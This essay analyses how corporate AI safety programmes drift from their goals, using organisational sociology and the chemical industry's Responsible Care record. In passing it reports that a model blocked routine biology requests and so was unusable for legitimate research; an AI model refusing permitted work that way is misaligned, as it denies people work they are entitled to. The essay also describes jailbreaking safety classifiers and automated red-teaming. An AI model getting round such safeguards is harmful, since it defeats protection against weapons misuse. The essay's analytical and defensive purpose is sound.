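# Why corporate AI safety programmes drift from their stated goals

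## What corporate AI safety programmes promise and how drift can be recognised

A corporate AI safety programme consists of the teams, tests, written policies and decision procedures a company uses to try to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm. The best-known programmes belong to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build "frontier" models, general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The harms at issue can be very large. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, though it describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary.

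Drift is a growing gap between the harm a company set up its programme to prevent and the harm the programme's work does prevent. A company can drift even with a full staff, a long policy and good intentions, and it can rewrite its whole policy without drifting, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from outside.

### The parts of a programme

Research teams study how to make models behave as their developers intend, and how to detect when they do not. Some researchers study the mechanisms inside a model that produce its behaviour. Others, known as red teams, attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Anthropic also employs investigators who look for people already misusing its models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse.

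A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For severe risks, the important comparison is between what a person could achieve with the model and without it. This real-world difference is hard to test directly, and Alaga and colleagues described efforts to link test results to it as "still nascent".

The evaluations feed into a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A typical framework covers how a model could lead to catastrophe, what evidence the company will gather about the model's abilities, which safeguards it will apply, and how it will make sure staff follow the policy. It centres on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic issued the first framework in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy*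 (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months of the first framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, while keeping its older framework as the foundation.

The results appear in system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a new model and describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. A risk report covers a company's models together. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

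The final step is deciding whether to release the model. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must themselves approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

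### From a goal to a test score

In a corporate AI safety programme, the company states a goal, writes a policy to serve it, turns the policy into daily practice and measures that practice. The outcome, whether less harm occurs, comes last, and nobody in the company controls it directly. Biological weapons are a good example because Anthropic has published something about every step.

The goal is to stop anyone from using an AI model to cause mass death with a pathogen. Anthropic puts this in terms people can argue about by saying that a developer should be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

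A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a similar threshold at OpenAI, which concerns help that lets a novice create known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI has since said that when its models approached this level in June 2025, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. For models beyond its own threshold, Anthropic promises measures including classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, red-teaming, and bounties for outsiders who find weaknesses.

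A classifier here is a separate AI model that screens conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, describes the design it was planning in October 2024. One classifier would examine the user's request, and another would score the answer piece by piece as the main model produced it, so that the system could step in before the answer was complete. In slower checks afterwards, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The practice consists of keeping all these checks running, up to date and applied to the right traffic.

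Testing how well the classifiers work involves trying to get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model give answers its safeguards should block. Anthropic worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a comparison between its own automated attack system and the outsiders who had competed for its bounties. The test paired 8 questions with each of 3 generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

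That result is useful to a company that wants to find its weaknesses early, but it is a long way from the goal. Connecting the two requires four assumptions, and the score would be the same if all of them were false. The first is that the eight questions resemble what a weapon-maker needs to know, and the second is that the weapon-maker's conversations pass through the classifiers. The third is that such people are held back by missing information and not by, say, a lack of laboratory skill. The fourth is that a person whom the classifiers stop will not simply turn to another developer's model.

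The policy also leaves some room for drift. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, but the goal concerns attackers, who also improve. The company adds that it expects to keep meeting the goal itself but cannot guarantee this against people who keep adapting. A score for resisting attacks also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the blocking prevents. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explained that its Fable 5 model handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research. A team that cared only about the score could improve it by restricting such research further.

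### Four conditions that look alike

Critics of AI companies often use one word, such as "safetywashing", for several different failures. It helps to separate four conditions, two of which have names from organisation theory. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that scholars had long concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked the gap between means and ends, and that this second gap is more common and more consequential.

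Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation's policy requires and what its staff do, and it can be identified by comparing the two. Anthropic had such a gap for eleven months, when contractors' conversations with its models ran without the biological-weapons filters, as the company disclosed in its risk report of 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million. The security commentary on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it raised its past risk rating for the category, though to no higher than "low".

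A gap like this need not involve bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and some without planning to. Not every gap matters, either. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found, for instance, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which probably put no one in danger. Eleven months without a filter is more serious, because the filter is what keeps dangerous answers from reaching users.

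Means–ends decoupling is a gap between a policy that is carried out and the result it was meant to bring about. Every employee could follow the policy fully without making harm less likely. Alaga and colleagues make the same distinction in their scheme for grading frameworks, where they judge a framework's effectiveness "if adhered to" separately from the chance that the company will adhere to it. To judge effectiveness, they look for a causal pathway, a plausible account of how the tests and safeguards lower risk. The classifiers would fail on this criterion if they ran perfectly on all traffic but the people they were meant to stop got help elsewhere, and an ordinary compliance check would not catch the failure. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, and its policy states that the review will concern "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review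 is well suited to finding a filter that somebody forgot to switch on, but it cannot establish whether a working filter reduces harm.

A programme may also lose its capacity to act. Its staff may follow the policy and know exactly what would reduce the risk, yet be unable to get the engineers, computing time or delay they need. One test is to ask what would happen if they found something serious in the week before a launch. Alaga and colleagues include a similar criterion, whether the people who implement a framework have the power to do so, but they place it under adherence. It should be a separate criterion, since a team without power can still comply with every procedure it has. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the formal duty to approve release decisions and to see that the work has enough resources, but only a record of refusals, delays and budgets could show how that authority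 works in practice. OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team in 2024 also raised doubt about whether a whole group of researchers had the power to act.

The last condition is open revision of the goal, in which a company changes its goal, announces the change and gives its reasons. A revision is open if outsiders can see the old commitment, the new one and the argument for the switch. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy passes that test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.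 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That is a serious charge, but a company can break its promises to the public while its work remains as closely tied to the harm as before, or becomes more so.

A changed policy is therefore not in itself proof of drift. The people who wrote the first thresholds in 2023 were guessing about models that did not yet exist, and some of the guesses were bound to be poor. Some revisions add constraints, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Trust the power to request outside review of risk reports. Others are ambiguous. After the three-day delay, the company lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but a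 company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would give the same explanation. Readers cannot tell which it was from the policy alone. They would need to know whether the longer interval produced better tests, and how much more capable models became in the meantime. Anthropic has a sensible standard for its published safety goals, which is to avoid making them less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach them.

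Drift is easier to miss when a policy's wording stays the same. The safeguards it prescribes can protect less and less as the models it covers grow more capable.

### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists described this kind of failure long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1940 essay, which he later reprinted in a collection. Merton (1957) argued that organisations need reliable behaviour, so they cultivate in their staff a stronger attachment to the rules than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The attachment then shifts from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which a means becomes an end in itself. Staff apply the rules in situations the rule-makers never foresaw, and the habits that make the organisation efficient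 in general make it fail in the particular case.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed under the American flag, with an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans claimed. Nobody involved was lazy or corrupt. Merton thought that careers built on seniority and steady promotion strengthened the habit, and that people inside the organisation seldom fully saw the problem.

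Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority describes another way organisations drift from their goals. The Authority was a government-owned electricity agency that explicitly aimed to involve local people in its decisions. *Dusty Books* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) recounts how powerful outside groups pressed the agency to recognise their interests, and how bringing those interests into its leadership displaced its original goals. Selznick also noticed that arrangements that really shared power tended to stay informal, because yielding to pressure looked improper, while formal ones often shared only the symbols of authority and the administrative burden. People studying an AI company therefore have reason to ask who can actually change a decision, not just which advisory boards exist.

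Merton traced drift to training and careers inside the organisation, while Selznick traced it to outside groups whose support the organisation needs. Neither work shows how often organisations drift from their goals. Merton relied mostly on general reasoning and anecdote, and Selznick studied a single agency.

### The missing outcome

For most of the harms these programmes exist to prevent, it is impossible to detect drift by tracking whether the harm falls. No AI model has yet contributed to a biological attack on the scale that the frameworks describe. Good safeguards could explain this, but so could an absence of serious attempts, models that are less useful to attackers than the companies fear, or luck. The misuse cases that a company catches and publishes help somewhat, but their number depends on how hard its investigators look as well as on how much misuse there is.

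So the evidence has to come from earlier in the chain, from policies, practices and measures. Anyone can read a policy, but practice is mostly visible to employees, and outsiders heard about the missing filters because Anthropic disclosed them. A single finding of that kind shows only that a gap existed. Drift is a growing gap, so showing it requires evidence from at least two dates, for example that lapses were lasting longer than they used to, or that a safeguard which once stopped most attackers now stops few.

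Safety tests can also become less informative over time. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models able to automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a new model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, according to rud.is, its best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell a safe level from a worrying one. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold then depends on judgement, and most of the people who know enough to judge work for the company that wants to release the model.

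## Adopting safety structures to gain legitimacy

Outsiders who cannot measure whether a safety programme prevents harm tend to judge it by what they can see, such as a safety team, a published policy and a review before each release. This gives a company a reason to set these up whether or not they work. Symbolic adoption means setting up a policy, team or procedure for the approval it brings, with little effect on daily work.

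The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), an essay mostly about schools, hospitals and ordinary firms. They asked why modern organisations had acquired so many departments and written procedures when researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and did not carry out decisions.

### From outside expectations to avoided inspection

Meyer and Rowan begin outside the organisation, with the beliefs that people in a modern society come to share about the proper way to pursue a given purpose and which experts and offices should pursue it. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking their effects, though the beliefs may be true. Workplace safety is one of their examples. Once lawmakers, unions and the public treat it as a field with its own professionals, everyone expects a large organisation to have a safety department.

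Organisations adopt the expected structure because approval brings resources. The structure makes it easier to borrow money, attract staff and defend the organisation's conduct after a failure, and an organisation without it looks negligent, sometimes in court. For example, no-smoking signs protect a company from a charge of negligence "regardless of their enforcement", and an economic forecast can reassure investors even if nobody has read it.

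The approved structure then gets in the way of the work. It costs money without adding to output, its general rules fit particular cases badly, and different outsiders want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan consider four solutions and find fault with all of them. An organisation that refuses the structure loses support, and one that cuts itself off to follow the rules rigidly soon disappoints the people it deals with. An organisation that admits the structure is for show destroys the structure's value, and one that promises reform concedes that its present structure is inadequate.

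The organisation keeps the structure but lets the work diverge from it. Managers delegate to professionals and do not check their work closely. Goals become vague and are defined by activity instead of results. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients". An AI company would be doing the same if it reported how many evaluations it had run but not what it had changed because of them.

Inspection would expose the gap between an organisation's formal structures and its actual work, and would suggest that managers do not trust their staff. Organisations therefore inspect rarely or only as a ritual. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because a settled relationship is more predictable than one that depends on checking.

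Meyer and Rowan expected this pattern mainly where output is hard to judge. It is harder to discredit a school by inspecting a graduate than a carmaker by inspecting a car. An AI company has both kinds of output. Customers can quickly tell whether a model writes working code, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety team prevented. On this theory, the company's safety work should be more ceremonial than its product work.

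The essay offers propositions for others to test and contains no data of its own. It is also less cynical than its reputation suggests. Meyer and Rowan thought that displays of confidence could be sincere, and that staff who believe in the official purpose often work hard behind the scenes to achieve it. Their proposition that organisations which adopt structures for legitimacy try to avoid scrutiny fits the AI record imperfectly, since Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters.

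### Why safety structures look alike

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* why organisations in the same field grow so similar. One of the three pressures they described is coercive pressure, which comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. OpenAI, for example, created a separate governance framework in response to Californian and European rules.

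Uncertainty creates mimetic pressure, because an organisation that does not know what to do copies one that seems to know. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing frontier safety frameworks, nobody had evidence about what a good framework looked like. But they may have copied Anthropic because they thought the idea was good.

Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. Model cards, short standard documents describing a model's performance and limits, came out of academic research on AI ethics. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that technology companies with well-established ethics teams required similar documentation before releasing a product.

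Safety structures that are similar across companies may still be useful, since useful practices spread too. But these pressures would spread a practice even if it did nothing, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Better evidence requires comparing outcomes between companies that adopted the practice and those that didn't. Nobody can yet make that comparison for catastrophic AI risk. It was possible in the American chemical industry because federal law required larger plants to report their toxic emissions.

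### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

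Every member of the association had to take part, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities without specifying results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

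King and Lenox saw two opposite predictions. The three pressures might improve members' conduct even without penalties: laggards would feel ashamed at meetings of chief executives, staff would absorb new norms, and firms would exchange methods that worked. Alternatively, firms might join for cover and then relax. To find out, the researchers followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For every year and branch of the industry they estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit, and scored each plant on the difference:

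relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch

Members began with higher emissions than was typical for their branches of the industry, and in the main regressions they then improved more slowly than non-members, by a statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The data therefore gave no evidence of a benefit and only shaky evidence of harm. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could truthfully point to large reductions.

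However, non-members sped up after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved for the industry.

Selection is also a problem, because firms whose plants are hard to clean up may be the keenest to join, which would make members look bad whatever the programme does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by using factors that affect whether a firm joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. Some of these factors were characteristics of the firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it should not change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. The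 factors also included whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

The working version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In a simple comparison, membership was associated with roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After the correction, the estimate fell to between 3% and 5% and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so most of the raw gap came from the kind of firm that joined. Letting the effect vary over time gave increases of 7% to 9%. The programme significantly reduced pollution per employee in only about 1% of the yearly observations of members' plants. In the final version, with 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9%. The estimate depends a good deal on the sample and the method, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

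These results differ from King and Lenox's partly because the studies used different data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had annual employee numbers for each plant, whereas King and Lenox had to reconstruct the figures for earlier years from a production index that plants reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

When the same pair studied accidents, they got the opposite result. Membership was associated with about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of more than two-thirds. The codes and the lack of penalties were the same in both studies, so the most likely explanation for the difference is the firms' own interest. An explosion destroys the owner's plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people and is hard to trace. King and Lenox had noticed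 that the industry was protecting its reputation more than the air or water, and accidents had ruined that reputation. A voluntary AI programme might similarly be good at preventing failures that immediately embarrass the company but bad at preventing those that harm people outside it.

The industry's attitude to inspection was also mixed. A former president of the association had invited the public to "track us" instead of trusting it. PIRG, a network of campaign groups, took up the invitation by telephoning 187 plants owned by members, and at 72 of them callers could not reach anyone to answer their questions (PIRG 1998). The survey came from a critic and is weak evidence about pollution, but it is relevant to whether the invitation was sincere.

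In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to Lenox that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had a mandatory security programme with outside verification. He also cited praise for Responsible Care from a United Nations summit. The outside verification directly addresses the criticism, but the praise is closer to what Meyer and Rowan called a ceremonial measure of worth, which helps an organisation's standing whether or not its plants pollute less. The pollution studies cover only the years before these changes, so they cannot show whether the reformed programme did better.

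### What ethics staff at technology companies could change

Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies, but two interview studies describe how people hired to make AI products more responsible fared there. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or similar worries. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 such professionals from eight companies in 2023. Most of their work concerned fairness, misinformation and harmful content. Teams working on catastrophic risk may have more power, so these studies are better evidence of how such a job can go wrong than of how often it does.

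Open hostility was rare. Most co-workers said they were glad to help, but problems began when helping meant delay. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers had set launch dates with investors in mind. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that no vice-president would speak up for a team holding up a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after a model was trained, which left little room to change it.

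The staff lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another spent an internship looking for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but never saw strong enough evidence. He had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation like this broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff depended on. Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling. Drawing on Bromley and Powell, they argue that even when companies carry out their ethics policies, those policies may be only loosely tied to the purpose they were meant to serve.

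The staff at the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied did make some changes. They added fairness measures to the systems engineers used to test new features, and built harmful-content filters that any team could use. Some companies had formal reviews before release, in which staff could require essential fixes, and senior leaders sometimes questioned whether a team had picked its most flattering data.

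But the staff had far more control over finding problems than over fixing them, because a fix may delay a product or remove features, while measurement doesn't interfere with the product team's plans. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in before a major launch learned that the product would ship in three months whatever the review found. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's practice of releasing the most basic version of a product that will do. Companies act on the problems that regulators, customers or the press might raise, and seldom on others.

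Some interviewees did not object to this division of labour. They thought product managers should make the final decision and that their own job was to supply good information. Somebody has to weigh risks against benefits, so overruling an adviser does not prove that a safety programme is only for show. The evidence is stronger where staff found a problem and nobody with authority considered it.

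The work also carried personal risks. Promotions depended on launches and measurable targets, so slowing a launch could damage a person's career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection. Several people told Ali and colleagues that the pressure fell hardest on staff from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off. After one company laid off a senior ethics employee, a volunteer informally took over part of that person's work.

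### Promises to governments and late safety reports

From July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models before release and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight of these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

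These scores measure how far outsiders can verify the companies' promises, and only indirectly whether the companies kept them. A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private, although they could let an outsider check it and publish the verdict. Conversely, a company that publishes thorough documents will score well even if its engineers ignore them, which is the case that most worried Meyer and Rowan.

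Missing reports are easier to establish because model release dates are public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental, although the public was already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next month, it opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1. Elon Musk's xAI promised to finish its safety framework by May 2025 but finished it in August. It also released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one the next month.

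Some of this reporting improved. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its frontier safety framework the same month. The earlier explanations also have some merit, since a minor update may not need a full report. But in each case the company itself decided whether terms such as "experimental" or "frontier" applied to a model, and therefore whether its promise covered that model. A report published weeks after release cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime, even if the company ran every test on time.

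### Faking, muddling through and becoming real

What might close such gaps depends partly on whether companies intend them. Crilly and colleagues studied multinationals and found both intended and unplanned gaps. They grouped firms of similar size in the same industry that differed in how far they carried out their social responsibility policies, then looked for the combinations of conditions associated with real implementation or the lack of it.

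Three of the 17 firms deliberately adopted social responsibility policies that they did not carry out. Outsiders had trouble seeing what these firms did, and their managers regarded social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and disagreed about what it required. In all three, the unit in charge of social responsibility was part of communications or corporate relations. In three other firms, the gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, emerged without a plan. Managers disagreed, outsiders made conflicting demands, and local units worked out their own answers. This happened even in industries where firms could not easily hide what they did. By the study's measure, these two patterns accounted for a little over half of the decoupling in the sample, so it probably arises in other ways too.

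The firms that did carry out their policies also did so in two ways. In some, managers agreed on what the company owed to society and made a central body responsible for applying it. In others, managers saw a business opportunity in being trusted. Outsiders could not easily check on these firms either, but that gave the firms a reason to be open, because wary partners would otherwise have avoided them. A company is therefore not necessarily faking just because outsiders cannot easily check on it.

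Both kinds of gap are plausible at AI companies, where much of the practice is hidden and outsiders disagree about what safety requires. Anthropic's missing filters look more like muddling through, since they affected one overlooked stream of conversations and the company reported the lapse itself. The late reports are harder to classify, because a company in a hurry and a company avoiding scrutiny would both publish late and have an explanation ready. A pattern over several releases is more informative, particularly if reports are late only when publishing on time would have been inconvenient.

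An organisation can end up using a structure it adopted only for show. In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal system for allocating budgets while its officials went on deciding in the old way. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who understood the system. The newcomers believed in it, and as they gained numbers and influence, they made the agency use it. This is a single case, but the same process could occur elsewhere, because organisations usually need competent people to maintain a convincing front.

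Ahlawat and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. At some companies, the ethics review before release was optional at first, and product teams ignored it. One AI ethics worker recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get them to come. The review later became compulsory with support from senior managers. But while the believers in Tilcsik's agency stayed long enough to gain influence, another AI ethics worker thought that teams like theirs could be "wiped out overnight".

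## Carrying out the policy and missing its purpose

When a company makes its ethics review compulsory, product teams attend, but nobody can tell from the attendance records whether their products then do less harm.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) notes that symbolic adoption of a policy depends on outsiders' trust. Organisations can no longer count on that trust. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) links the rapid growth of auditing since the 1980s, especially in Britain and North America, to a general loss of trust in organisations.

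### What inspection leaves open

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argued that this pressure pushes organisations to follow their policies, but that this may contribute little to the goal. An inspector can easily check that staff attended a training course and filed a report, but it is much harder to find out whether either changed anything. Monitoring therefore tends to close the gap between policy and practice while leaving a gap between practice and result. It may make the second gap harder to notice, because an organisation with complete records looks successful.

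In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profit organisations around San Francisco about strategic planning, a business practice that funders and governments had begun to expect of charities. A strategic plan sets out an organisation's goals and how it will reach them within a set time. Of the 200 organisations, 93 had a plan or were writing their first. Some never put theirs into practice, because they lacked the will or the skill. Others made planning a real routine but struggled to connect it with the charity's purpose, a pattern the researchers call symbolic implementation. The documents that leaders described as strategic plans also varied greatly, so an inspector who asked only whether a charity had one would have learned very little. The study compared how leaders said they used their plans, but did not measure benefits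 to the people the charities served.

Their definition also covers practices that achieve their own aims but have little to do with the organisation's main purpose, such as an office recycling scheme. For a safety programme, a policy that fails to achieve its own aim is more worrying.

Bromley and Powell predicted three consequences for organisations that try to monitor work whose effects are hard to see. The first is growing internal complexity, because somebody has to choose the indicators, collect the figures and answer the auditors' questions. Bromley and colleagues quote Michael Power, who studied the spread of auditing, as saying that new units set up to manage audits are an early sign of decoupling. It is a weak sign, since an organisation that takes inspection seriously needs such units too.

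They also expected perpetual reform. If nobody can tell whether the last reform worked, critics can always ask for another, and managers have no result that would end the argument. The many revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could be an example, though a company learning quickly about a new technology would also revise its policy often.

Finally, they expected resources to drift away from core goals. Preparing evidence for an auditor takes time away from the work itself. Managers may also begin to choose work because it produces good evidence, which does more damage because it changes what the organisation does as well as how much it does.

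### How strict rules can work against the goal

Bromley and Powell described a gap between practice and result that monitoring does not close. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made the stronger claim that efforts to make practice match policy can widen that gap. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which let producers use a label if they meet certain social or environmental rules.

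The argument starts from opacity, the difficulty of seeing what organisations do, what their actions cause and how large the effects are. Wijen traces opacity to three sources. The first is that causes interact. Poverty, for example, has economic, political and historical causes that affect one another, so a farm owner trying to reduce it may overlook something important. The second is that practices vary. Producers in different places work differently, so one who imitates others may copy the wrong neighbour. The third is that behaviour is hard to observe. Shoppers cannot tell from a piece of fruit how the grower treated the workers, so a grower can claim the benefits of a label without paying for better conditions.

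The people who run a standard therefore face producers who do not know what to pay attention to, do not know how to comply, or do not want to comply. They respond with detailed, uniform rules. They offer rewards such as higher prices, and back them with inspections and the threat of losing the label. They also teach one set of "best practices", which helps producers who lack knowledge and makes inspection easier. Wijen expects that without these measures, many producers in an opaque field would comply only on paper.

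All of these measures reduce the producer's discretion, but complicated problems in varied places often require it. Wijen's main example is the outright ban on child labour found in many sustainability standards. The ban is clear, easy to check and hard to object to. But a poor family may depend on what its children earn, and if the farm enforces the ban, the family may no longer be able to afford school. Small farmers described this risk in a report by critics of Fairtrade. The ban would then hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, even though every farm obeyed it.

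Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide a minimum amount and quality of schooling. That rule fits the problem more closely, but it is much harder to enforce and would be easier for a dishonest employer to abuse. An inspector can see whether children are working on the day of a visit, but needs time and judgement to find out how many hours they worked last month and whether their lessons were any good.

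The example shows how a ban could backfire, but not that this one does more harm than good. The farmers spoke of a risk, and Wijen gives no figures for how many children left school because of the ban or how many it kept out of harmful work. A complaint from the same report, that requiring farmers to join cooperatives had strengthened abusive local cocoa bosses, has the same weakness.

Strict rules also discourage invention. A producer who knows the local soil and people may think of something better than the prescribed practice, but could lose the label by using it. Rules become outdated, too. Wijen mentions fixed quotas for fish stocks, which can become counterproductive because fish migrate.

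Wijen concludes that the designers of a standard face a trade-off between compliance and achieving the standard's goals. If they tighten the rules, more producers comply, but the rules fit the problem less well. Loosening the rules lets honest producers do better work but also lets dishonest ones do nothing. The trade-off is weaker where behaviour and results are easier to see. In athletics, for example, strict drug testing need not interfere with fair competition.

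Wijen proposes three ways to soften this problem. Designers can use simulations or scenarios to look for side effects before they settle on a rule. They can select members who share the goal and train them in it, so that fewer rules are needed. Or they can keep a short list of universal principles and write separate rules for different settings, such as small fisheries with little data. All three depend on trusting somebody's judgement, and Wijen concedes that training will not make purely self-interested members share the goal. Researchers have since examined how four companies restrain means–ends decoupling in practice.

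The overall argument is conceptual. Wijen notes that some studies of sustainability standards find benefits while others find modest effects, no effects or even harm, and suggests that opacity may explain the disagreement. That is plausible, but the theory is compatible with all of these results, so none of them supports it much.

### Counting toilets

Ramoglou and colleagues studied over time how a new measure changed the work of an international development charity, which they call TDO to protect its identity. TDO ran projects in Asia on energy, food, water and poverty, and had a good reputation for small pilot projects designed around local conditions. When people in the donor countries began to worry about whether charities managed aid money well, TDO's head office in Britain responded with an accounting system for the whole organisation, built around the number of people who benefited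 from its work.

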